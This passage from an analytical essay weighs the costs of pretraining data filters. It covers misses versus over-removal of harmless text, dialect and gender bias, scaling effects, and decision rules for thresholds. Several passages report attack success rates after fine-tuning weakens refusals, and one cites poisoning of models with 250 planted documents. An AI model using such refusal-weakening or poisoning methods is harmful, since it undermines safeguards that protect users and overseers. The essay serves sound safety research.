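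The proportions of toxic text are also far from those a filter deals with. In C4, 0.6 percent of documents score 0.5 or more. If the gain from DPO were proportional at low levels, that share of toxic text would lower toxicity by only about 0.6 points. The experiment also has no comparison arm with the same amount of harmless forum chat, so some of the improvement could come from informal language or from the roughly 2 billion extra tokens.

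Maini and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered text and another only on documents with a safety score of 0, the safest level. They then trained both models to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on arithmetic word problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After this fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 38.8 percent of the time against the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8 percent of the time against the model trained only on the safest documents.

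They argue that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. If so, the correctly removed documents were the ones that mattered. But a cut-off just above 0 also removes every document that either of their two scorers wrongly rated 1 or higher, such as the Christmas worksheets, and no arm restored only those harmless documents. The 5-point gap could also be partly chance, since attack success rates varied that much between some otherwise identical runs in Reddy and colleagues' experiments.

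### What fills the gap

Maini and colleagues then added replacements to the text that scored 0. Rewritten versions of the mildly unsafe documents brought attack success down to 33.6 percent. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent. With the same cut-off, attack success ranged from 5 points higher than with no filtering to 19 points lower, depending on what replaced the removed text.

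The loss from removing a single harmless document also depends on what replaces it. Suppose harmless documents near the threshold are worth 1.2 times as much for training as an average web page. A developer with plenty of unused web pages replaces each one with an average page and loses 0.2 of a page. A developer who has run out of text must repeat a page already used in training. If a repeat is worth 0.7 of a new page, that developer loses 0.5 of a page. If a miss does as much harm as losing 5 pages, the cost ratio is 25 for the developer with spare text and 10 for the developer without it. In the invented corpus, those ratios lead to thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, even though the scorer and documents are the same.

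Neither of the two toxicity experiments measured what happens when a smaller corpus means less training. Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues each trained all their models for the same number of steps, however much text the filter left, so the filtered models trained on less varied text and repeated it more often.

Another experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests that the amount of text removed mattered less than the kind. A quality filter that kept only 46 percent of C4 improved question answering by 0.7 percent, while the toxicity filter that kept 61 percent lowered it by 2.7 percent. A much larger model that needs every available token might still perform worse if a filter removed half of them, even if that half was lower in quality.

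### Knowledge in neighboring fields

Over-removal hurts most when little other text covers the subject. Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile. Removing biomedical papers, which made up 15 percent of the text, lowered the model's score on biomedical questions by 5.8 percent. Removing the other academic papers, which made up 13 percent, raised its score on academic questions by 2.2 percent, while removing general web pages lowered that score by 5.9 percent. The researchers suspect that web pages and books cover most of the material in the academic questions.

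A filter for biological or chemical weapons is likely to remove specialist text that has few substitutes. The strict Wikipedia filter of Shilov and colleagues removed whole neighboring fields along with biology, which set the model back in those fields by the equivalent of two thirds of its training. That filter was deliberately crude, and a classifier that separates dangerous virology from the rest should do much less damage. A test of general knowledge could easily miss either loss, because few of its questions cover the affected subjects.

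### Whose text filters remove

Filters often remove text by or about some groups at higher rates. One of the clearest examples is the obscenity list used to filter C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter, using a classifier to find documents in African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. The list removed 37 percent of those documents, compared with about 8 percent of all documents. Most of the 16 automated filters they tested were also more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

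Some of these removals are arguably correct. Many of the documents are hip-hop lyrics, which often contain words on the list. Native speakers judged that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to produce. They also found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier picked out, so the 37 percent figure applies to a mixed group of texts.

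Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of named people each filter would remove from a sample of the web. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
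| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Every filter except Perspective removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same background, but the gap varied by filter. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, while Perspective removed mentions of all four groups at nearly the same rate. The classifiers also flagged different sentences. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

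Some of the gap comes from correct removals. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so a filter for sexual content was often removing what it was meant to remove. The filtering may still skew the model if the remaining training data mentions women less often or in a narrower range of roles.

Stranisci and colleagues report much higher rates, but only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within that set, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, the list flagged 99.3 percent, Dolma's classifier 8.1 percent, and HateBERT, a hate-speech model, 0.4 percent.

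The figures show that when a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, the sentence usually contains a sexual term. This doesn't mean the list deletes three quarters of everything written about them. A word list also can't distinguish pornography from sex education. The 500 sentences that annotators read are too few to give a reliable error rate for each group.

These audits count documents and sentences but don't measure effects on a model. Welbl and colleagues measured some of those effects. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for text about women. Among the ethnic groups they tested, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering raised its loss the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to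 predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

They warn that a small difference in average loss doesn't prove that a filter is fair, because bad outputs can cluster in a few topics. Their thresholds removed 15 to 78 percent of all documents, so the results provide little evidence about a filter that removes 1 percent of the mentions of a group.

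Filtering can also benefit the groups whose text it removes. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African American English as prompts, human raters judged 11 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations toxic, compared with 2 percent of the most strictly filtered model's. For white-aligned English, the rate fell from 10 to 4 percent. With 100 samples per setting, the difference between the two dialects is well within the margin of error.

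### Why some studies found no loss

Several experiments seem to contradict these results. Chen and colleagues detected no loss on harmless subjects, and *Deep Ignorance* reports no loss in unrelated abilities after 8 to 9 percent of documents were removed. Dolma's stricter toxicity filter improved capability.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how much text their filters removed. When Longpre and colleagues removed 5 to 14 percent of the data, question-answering performance fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percent. On a test where the unfiltered model scores 56 percent, as in *Deep Ignorance*, this would be a loss of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The four filtered models in that study differed by up to 2.4 points, so its tests could not have revealed such a small loss. The large losses in the toxicity studies appeared only when filters removed at least a quarter of the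 text.

The effect of removing harmless documents also depends on the type of harm. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is concentrated in a small number of documents with a distinctive vocabulary, and removing them leaves most other subjects intact. Insults, sex and violence appear in novels, news, lyrics and everyday conversation, so a toxicity filter removes text from many more kinds of writing. The weapons studies also measured capability with exams and similar tests, which would not detect a weaker understanding of hate speech or of a dialect.

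None of this explains the result from Dolma, whose stricter filter removed about as much text as the two lowest thresholds in the experiments of Longpre and colleagues but had the opposite effect on capability. Unlike Longpre and colleagues, Dolma's developers deleted sentences and kept the rest of each page, used a different classifier, tested their models without fine-tuning, and had enough filtered text to finish each test run without repeating any. The supply of fresh text seems the most likely reason for the opposite results, but nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so a developer can't assume that a new toxicity filter will or won't lower capability.

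## Do the costs change as models grow?

Researchers have measured nearly all of these costs on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because few can afford to train a larger model several times. A threshold chosen on a small model suits a large one only if the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of an over-removal is about the same for both. The large model needs a lower threshold if that ratio rises with model size, and a higher one if it falls.

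### Filtering medical text at several scales

Rathi and Radford ran the most detailed experiments on this question. They removed medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a corpus of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. Larger models trained on proportionally more text.

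Some of the filters removed whole documents. Others worked on single tokens, keeping the document in the corpus but preventing the model from learning to predict the medical words in it. Loss masking, the milder version, still let the model see those words as context for the ones that followed, while token removal, the stricter version, hid them behind a placeholder.

They measured the effect by estimating how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as a filtered one. For filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters, the estimate was about 30 times less compute with document filtering and more than 7,000 times less with token removal. Both factors rose with model size. Compute in this setup grows with roughly the square of model size, so a factor of 30 means the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330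 million parameters. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to about 20 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did as well as the unfiltered model on most other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale, but their factors compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one trained with the same compute. The larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than the smaller ones, though they improved more slowly with scale than unfiltered models did. A developer who wants to keep a model's dangerous knowledge below some level should look at the absolute level, which rose. One possible reason is that the largest model was trained on about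 30 times as much text as the smallest, so at a constant miss rate, about 30 times as much medical text got past the filter.

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering also grew with model size. When Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier on labels for whole documents or sentences instead of single tokens, the resulting filter was slightly worse, and the difference widened as models grew. Both results suggest that a scorer's mistakes matter more in larger models, although neither separates misses from over-removals.

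### Tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford set most of their thresholds to maximize F1. In one experiment with models of 521 million parameters, they varied the threshold for both kinds of filter so that each removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For any given loss of medical knowledge, the models trained with token filtering were better at biology.

The advantage of filtering smaller units comes from documents that mix subjects. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents for removal, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. About 77 percent of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter has to either let many short medical passages through or discard a great deal of other text. Moving its threshold reduces one error but increases the other, whereas filtering smaller units can reduce both.

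Document filtering also made the 1.8-billion-parameter model harder to control. After the researchers trained it to refuse medical questions and answer others, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often.

### Random labeling errors

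To find out how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If a classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the final error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

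The classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89 percent of tokens, so a was 0.89. Flipping 5 percent of its labels raises the error rate from 11 percent to 14.9 percent.

The filter's effectiveness fell roughly as a power law in the error rate. Under a power law, doubling the error rate from 11 to 22 percent divides effectiveness by the same factor as doubling it from 22 to 44 percent. The first few percentage points of additional error therefore reduce effectiveness the most, because little effectiveness remains at high error rates.

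The measured effect of flipping labels doesn't show the cost of either type of error separately, because every flip rate produces a mixture of both, and the mixture depends on how common the unwanted text is. Suppose the classifier labels 200 of 1,000 tokens as medical. Flipping 5 percent of the labels creates 10 misses and 40 over-removals, or four over-removals for each miss. If the classifier had labeled only 5 tokens as medical, the same flip rate would create 199 over-removals for each miss.

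The misses probably caused most of the drop, since removing non-medical text would hardly help a model predict medical articles. But that measure leaves out how the over-removals affected performance on other subjects. To measure both effects, a researcher could flip only medical labels in one series of models and only non-medical labels in another, then test every model on medicine and biology. Random flips would still differ from real mistakes, which tend to cluster in particular kinds of text.

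### Strict filtering with a weak scorer

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold far enough and trains a large enough model. A very low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can learn other subjects from what is left. If this is right, over-removals do less damage as models grow.

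The idea was tested by training models with up to 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds. With stricter filtering, larger models came closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much else. However, stricter filtering also made all the models worse at predicting non-medical text, so a developer would need extra compute to compensate.

The experiment used their best classifier, so the claim about poor classifiers is an inference. A poor classifier would have to remove more harmless text to catch the same amount of medical text. The argument also depends on the remaining text covering the same subjects and being enough to train the larger model.

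### Can larger models learn from fewer misses?

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples retrieved by a search tool. Their fine-tuning results support this concern: larger filtered models needed less medical text, relative to their pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. They want researchers to extend the tests to models with more than 7 billion parameters.

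Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same level of protection. They base this on experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 planted documents were enough to poison models at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an ordinary filter could also let through no more than 250 harmful documents, it could miss 0.48 percent of those in the invented corpus of 10 million documents, but only 0.024 percent in a corpus 20 times as large.

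Applying results about planted trigger phrases to ordinary harmful text is a large extrapolation. Shilov and colleagues' own scaling experiments covered models of only 8 to 64 million parameters and tested gradient masking rather than filtering.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) provides more direct evidence on knowledge. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. At a fixed share of biographies, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a critical model size, recall quickly rose to more than 60 percent.

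The share of biographies had a critical value too. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. More training hardly helped, and at a share of 20 percent the model still failed after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A small model reduces its prediction error most by using its capacity for common patterns in web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful of these patterns, so storing rare facts becomes worthwhile. The critical share therefore falls as models grow, following a power law. The researchers also confirmed this with real facts from Wikipedia.

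A harm filter's misses can therefore look harmless when tested on a small model. A developer who saw no effect at 100 million parameters might raise the threshold, and the full-size model might then learn what the filter let through. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give little or no indication of what larger ones will learn from a small domain. Their biographies made up at least 10 percent of the text in these tests, far more than harmful documents do in a typical corpus, so we can't use the results to predict the size at which a real model would start to learn from misses.

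In the one direct test on images, missed unsafe images did not do more harm in the larger model. Friedrich and colleagues trained models with 1.2 and 3.6 billion parameters on image collections that were either free of unsafe images or 1.2 percent unsafe. The unsafe images raised the share of unsafe outputs by 4.0 percentage points in the smaller model and 3.4 in the larger, a difference well within the margin of error. This fits their finding that the proportion of unsafe images matters more than the number. But a threefold increase in size is small, and what a model tends to draw may change with size differently than its knowledge of rare facts does.

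### Quality filters and compute

Researchers have studied the effect of scale on quality filters more than on harm filters, and their results bear mainly on the cost of over-removal. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to test questions and compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of the text. Keeping 3 percent was best for training runs below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, 10 percent was best around 10²², and 30 percent beyond 10²³. The best percentage to keep followed the formula

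F = 0.00004 × C^0.25,

where C is the number of operations.

The models behind the formula used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so applying it to larger runs is extrapolation. Taken literally, the formula implies no filtering above about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, although the researchers caution that another curve might fit better near 100 percent. The best cutoff moved much more slowly when they trained for longer without changing the model size.

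In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with more conventional quality classifiers and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The best cutoff varied between compute budgets, but they found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the other study found a trend because of extrapolation.

In one reported case, small models were a good guide to larger ones. Researchers degraded some documents in a controlled way by scrambling the order of their tokens, then tested when training on cleaner text helped a model predict the scrambled text. The pattern changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Small models can therefore be reliable for some comparisons between datasets, even if they are unreliable for choosing a cutoff.

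*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares standard quality filters with no filtering, using models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters trained on samples of Common Crawl. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model did better with four of the five filters than with none, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the data, did better on the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters.

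They also deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters or real documents with the words in random order. This made small models worse, but the effect shrank as models grew. After long training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with scrambled documents added, except when these outnumbered the ordinary text eight to one.

This is the best evidence that over-removal could do more damage as models grow. A large model that has run out of fresh text can benefit from even poor documents, so deleting them hurts it. The effect may be a long way off for the largest corpora. Mohri and colleagues project that using all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would beat a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Harm filters also usually remove only a few percent of the text, whereas that standard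 filter removes 87 percent.

### Why harmless junk is different

These findings don't imply that large models can safely train on harmful text. Mohri and colleagues measured how well their models predicted ordinary web pages and educational text, and a model can do that well and still be able to explain how to make a nerve agent. Training on an accurate weapons manual might even improve the score, because the manual is coherent technical writing.

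They suggest that a large model is resilient to junk because it has enough capacity to handle bad text separately, which keeps that text from interfering with the rest. In their experiments, scrambled documents stopped being an advantage when the model had to predict a document's first word, before the context could show whether the document was scrambled. This explanation is a reason for concern about harmful text, because a model that keeps harmful instructions separate in the same way has still learned them, and a user's request can supply the context that brings them out.

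Mohri and colleagues also expect some text to harm models of any size. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. They found few such documents in Common Crawl. For four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Ordinary pages don't contradict harmful instructions, so no such majority protects a model from them.

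### Which cost is likelier to rise?

For specific dangerous knowledge, the cost of a miss is more likely to rise with model size than the cost of an over-removal. Larger models can store rarer facts, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments the advantage of better filters grew with model size. The evidence on over-removal is mixed. Larger models can learn more from the text that remains, but they also need more text and can make better use of the text a filter would remove. For tendencies such as rudeness, there is too little evidence to predict whether the costs will rise or fall.

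A threshold tuned on small models is more likely to be too high than too low for a filter aimed at dangerous knowledge, but nobody can yet say by how much. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate at most, because none of these studies measured both costs separately at several model sizes.

### Testing a threshold at several sizes

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by repeating the four-arm experiment at several model sizes and checking whether the cost ratio changes. In the invented results below, the ratio rises by about 41 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The last two rows are extrapolations.

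| Parameters | Relative compute per run | Cost ratio | Best threshold in the invented corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 320 million | 10 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 3.2 billion | 1,000 | 23 (predicted) | 0.3 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 32 (predicted) | 0.3 |

All three tests favor a threshold of 0.5, but the trend across them suggests 0.3 for the model with 10 billion parameters. Twelve runs at each of the three small sizes would take about 13 percent of the compute of one full-size run. But if each measured ratio has a standard error of 20 percent, the 95 percent range for the largest model is about 14 to 76, which is compatible with either threshold. If twelve more runs at 3.2 billion parameters gave the predicted ratio of 23, the range would narrow to about 20 to 52, which is enough to choose between the thresholds. Those runs would take more compute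 than one full-size run, so the developer has to decide whether the narrower range justifies them.

Before relying on a trend, the developer should fit it without the largest tested size and check whether it predicts the result at that size. The tests need a measure that works on small models. Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from exams below their largest size, so they used prediction error for the smaller models. Models of every size should also be trained with the same ratio of text to parameters and the same share of harmful documents, or the trend will partly reflect differences in these.

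Starting every experimental arm from the same filtered checkpoint saves compute but may hide the effect of harmful documents missed early in training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 percent of training unfiltered, filtering the rest was about ten times less effective than filtering throughout.

Extrapolating a smooth trend can't predict a sudden jump like the one Gu and colleagues found. To look for one, the developer can raise the share of harmful text for each small model size until the model starts to learn it, then extrapolate how that critical share falls as models grow. If the filter would leave more than the predicted critical share in the full-size corpus, the developer should expect the large model to learn from the harmful text the filter misses, even if none of the small models did.

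## How can measured costs be turned into a threshold?

Suppose a developer removes documents that score 0.5 or more and is considering lowering the threshold to 0.3. In the invented corpus of 10 million documents, the change would remove another 5,000 harmful documents and 95,000 harmless ones. The developer has tested both groups with the four-arm design. In the invented results, removing the harmful documents lowers the rate of harmful answers by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 1.5. Removing the harmless ones lowers the score on a capability exam by 0.2 points, with an interval of 0 to 0.4.

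### From two effects to a cost ratio

On average, the harmful documents add 0.2 points of harmful behavior per 1,000 (1.0 ÷ 5). The harmless ones add about 0.0021 points of capability per 1,000 (0.2 ÷ 95). To compare the two, the developer needs an exchange rate, E, which is the number of capability points they would give up to reduce harmful behavior by one point.

The cost ratio is then

R = E × (1.0 ÷ 5,000) ÷ (0.2 ÷ 95,000) = 95 × E.

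At an exchange rate of one, a miss in this band is 95 times as bad as an over-removal. The band contains 19 harmless documents for every harmful one, so removing it is worthwhile at any ratio above 19. At the least favorable end of each interval (0.5 points less harmful behavior and 0.4 points less capability), the ratio is about 24, so the results support removal throughout both intervals. At the most favorable ends, the capability loss is zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

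For the 0.1 to 0.3 band, the ratio has to exceed 99. If the same costs apply there, the best estimate of 95 is slightly too low, but the range from 24 upward includes ratios on both sides of 99, so the experiment does not settle the decision for that band.

Changing only the exchange rate, to 0.5, halves every ratio. The best estimate for the 0.3 to 0.5 band falls to about 48, which still favors removing it, but the worst case falls to 12, so the decision is now uncertain even for this band.

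The calculation assumes that each group of documents affects only one of the two outcomes. If removing the harmful documents also lowered the exam score by 0.1 points, the developer would subtract that loss from the benefit, and the ratio at an exchange rate of one would fall from 95 to about 86.

### How much certainty is enough?

The worst case exaggerates the doubt, because it assumes that both estimates are off in the unfavorable direction at once. If their errors are independent, the chance that both true values lie beyond those ends is about 1 in 1,600. The net gain from removing the band gives a fairer picture. In capability points, it is

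E × 1.0 − 0.2, with a margin of √((E × 0.5)² + 0.2²).

At an exchange rate of one, this comes to 0.8 ± 0.54 points. At 0.5, it is 0.3 ± 0.32 points, so the interval just includes zero. If the plausible values follow a normal distribution, there is about a 97 percent probability that removal is the right choice at that rate.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) argues that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the best expected result, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. In its example, a person hurrying home has timed two bus routes, which average 30 and 35 minutes, and should take the faster one even if the confidence intervals overlap. By the same reasoning, the developer should also remove the band at an exchange rate of 0.5. The interval helps with the separate decision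 of whether to collect more evidence.

### Choosing the exchange rate

The exchange rate depends on how much someone values each outcome, so experiments can't determine it. Two developers with identical results can reasonably choose different thresholds.

In medicine, researchers often ask the people who make the decisions what trade-offs they would accept. As Vickers and colleagues explain, a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Application of GRADE* describes a guideline panel on cow's milk allergy whose members estimated how likely the allergy must be before they would start treatment, and how unlikely before they would rule it out. A developer could similarly ask decision-makers how many points on the exam they would give up to reduce harmful answers from 12 to 11 percent.

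The developer's staff could set the rate, but they bear only part of either cost. Students and researchers lose out when a model knows less biology, and the victims of misuse may never have used the model. A panel that includes outside experts and people from affected groups would have a better claim, as might a regulator for weapons knowledge. Whoever sets the rate should do so before seeing which threshold each rate leads to, because otherwise it is easy to pick a rate that justifies a threshold somebody already wanted.

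The rate also applies only to a particular pair of tests. In image experiments, Friedrich and colleagues found that the measured effect of a miss depends heavily on the share of adversarial prompts. One point of harmful answers on a test made up entirely of attacks therefore matters much less than one point in ordinary use, and a panel needs to know which test the points come from to give a meaningful answer.

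### Reporting a range

Since people will disagree about the exchange rate, a developer can publish the range of rates for which each threshold is best. The table gives these ranges for the invented corpus, first using the best estimates and then using the least favorable ends of both intervals.

| Threshold | Exchange rates, best estimates | Exchange rates, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.2 | 0.17 to 0.8 |
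| 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.04 | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 to 105 | 4.2 to 421 |

Someone who would trade one point for one point gets a threshold of 0.3 in both columns, while someone with a rate of 0.5 gets 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. People with different values can look up their own thresholds and see when their disagreement doesn't affect the choice. For example, a panel split between rates of 0.3 and 0.9 would agree on a threshold of 0.3 under the best estimates.

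The developer should fix the range in advance and include only rates that somebody might defend. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots a diagnostic model's results for cut-offs from 5 to 95 percent, but bases its conclusions on a range set beforehand, 5 to 30 percent. Using a 5 percent cut-off means treating a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while using a 30 percent cut-off means treating it as about 2.3 times as bad.

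*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) averages a classifier's losses over a limited range of cost ratios. This is a good way to compare two harm scorers before anyone has settled on a cost ratio. The table is more useful for choosing a threshold, because an average doesn't show the cost ratios at which the best threshold changes.

### Applying the ratio to other documents

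In the table, only the boundary between 0.5 and 0.3 is based on measurements of the documents it affects. The developer doesn't need the cost ratio for that band, because the document counts cancel out and the rule reduces to removing the band if E × 1.0 is greater than 0.2. Simply comparing models trained at the two thresholds would have led to the same decision.

The developer needs the counts of harmful and harmless documents to apply the results to another band. The 0.1 to 0.3 band has 3,000 harmful and 297,000 harmless documents. At the measured effects per document, removing this band would lower harmful behavior by 0.60 points and capability by 0.63 points. This prediction assumes that harmful documents do the same average damage in both bands, and that harmless documents have the same average value.

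At an exchange rate of one, a change of about 4 percent in either cost would reverse the decision on this band. If its harmful documents are milder and do 20 percent less damage each, the ratio is 76 and the developer should keep the band. If many of them are written in code words and do twice the damage, the ratio is 190 and the developer should remove it. Either cost could also change once the developer removes the first band. The decision on the 0.3 to 0.5 band would change only if the ratio were wrong by a factor of five.

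### When is another experiment worth its price?

Another experiment is worth running only if it might change the decision, and its value depends on how much the developer would lose by deciding wrongly now. To estimate this loss, the developer draws many pairs of plausible effects from the uncertainty in the results, calculates the gain from the best choice for each pair, and averages those gains. The developer then subtracts the expected gain of the choice they would make today. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any experiment could be worth.

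Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, applied the idea to a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. With data from 1,000 patients, they estimated that knowing the true risks would have brought 87 percent more benefit than using the model, which suggests that a larger sample might be worthwhile.

In the invented example, perfect information about the decision on the 0.3 to 0.5 band would be worth only about 0.002 capability points at an exchange rate of 0.5. That decision is formally uncertain, but the developer is probably right already, and if not, the loss is probably small. For the 0.1 to 0.3 band at an exchange rate of one, perfect information would be worth about 0.13 points, or more if the developer doubts that the measured costs apply there. An experiment on that band as precise as the first one would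 capture about three quarters of this value.

To compare the value of the information with the compute needed to get it, the developer has to convert capability into compute. Suppose that 1 percent more pretraining compute adds 0.2 points of capability. Perfect information about the lower band is then worth about 0.6 percent of the compute for a full-size run. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters, twelve experimental runs would take 0.12 percent of a full-size run at 100 million parameters, 1.2 percent at 320 million and 12 percent at 1 billion. Only the runs at 100 million parameters take less compute than the information is worth, and they are also the least reliable guide to the full-size model. If the developer expects to reuse the threshold for ten models, the information is worth ten times as much, and the runs at 320 million parameters become worthwhile too.

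### A third action for uncertain documents

Besides keeping or removing a document, the developer can send it to a second classifier, have a language model rewrite it, tag it as harmful, or mask only its harmful tokens. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to decide. If either error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the system should decline whenever a document's probability of being harmful is between 20 and 80 percent.

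Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the rule for errors with unequal costs. A third action with a fixed cost t per document is best when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

t ÷ C_FN < p < 1 − t ÷ C_FP.

A third action is best for some values of p only if its cost, t, is less than C_FN × C_FP ÷ (C_FN + C_FP). At a cost ratio of 95, that limit is 0.99 times the cost of deleting a harmless document, so almost any third action that costs less than such a deletion would be best for some documents.

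This version assumes that the third action prevents both errors, as careful human review might. Most third actions leave some harm in and lose some useful text. Let m be the cost of applying the action to a harmful document, as a share of the cost of a miss, and v the cost of applying it to a harmless document, as a share of the cost of an over-removal. Both include the cost of processing the document. The action's expected cost is

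p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × v × C_FP.

A third action beats keeping the document if its expected cost is less than p × C_FN, and it beats removing the document if that cost is less than (1 − p) × C_FP. Both can be true for some value of p only if m + v is less than 1, which means the action has to do better than random deletion. Deleting 30 percent of documents at random leaves 70 percent of the harm and causes 30 percent of the loss, so m + v is exactly 1.

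Suppose a second classifier misses 20 percent of the harmful documents it receives, wrongly removes 10 percent of the harmless ones, and has a running cost equivalent to 0.01 over-removals per document. Rewriting leaves 5 percent of the harm, loses 30 percent of the value of harmless text, and has a running cost equivalent to 0.1 over-removals per document. The table shows the total costs, measured in over-removals, at a cost ratio of 95.

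| Action | 0.3 to 0.5 band | 0.1 to 0.3 band |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 475,000 | 285,000 |
| Remove | 95,000 | 297,000 |
| Second classifier | 105,500 | 89,700 |
| Rewrite | 62,250 | 133,350 |

Rewriting is the best action in the upper band, and using the second classifier is best in the lower band. In the lower band, where keeping everything is about as good as removing everything, the second classifier avoids about 195,000 over-removals compared with keeping everything. This is worth 0.41 capability points, three times as much as knowing for certain whether to keep or remove the band. The same actions are also best at an exchange rate of 0.5, so people could agree on them even if they disagree about the rate.

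The second classifier does worse than simple removal in the upper band because its results can't usefully change the decision there. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes the same point about a tuberculosis test, which is useful only if the result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. A document from the upper band that the second classifier clears still has a 1.2 percent chance of being harmful, down from 5 percent. That is above the 1.04 percent cut-off at this cost ratio, so the developer should still remove it. In the lower band, clearance reduces the probability from 1 to 0.2 percent, and the developer can keep the document.

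Tagging keeps the text but marks it as harmful. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random positions in unsafe passages, equal to 5 percent of their length. When the model writes, a search procedure can then discard the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. After fine-tuning on arithmetic, attack success was 20.0 percent for a model trained on their rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, and about 8 percent when tagging was added. Attack success was about 30 percent when they introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining. Tagging seems best suited to preventing bad behavior in models whose developer controls how they generate text. For dangerous knowledge, m could be close to 1, because the model still trains on the information. Masking harmful tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medical ones, should have a low v for documents that mix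 subjects, since most of the text remains.

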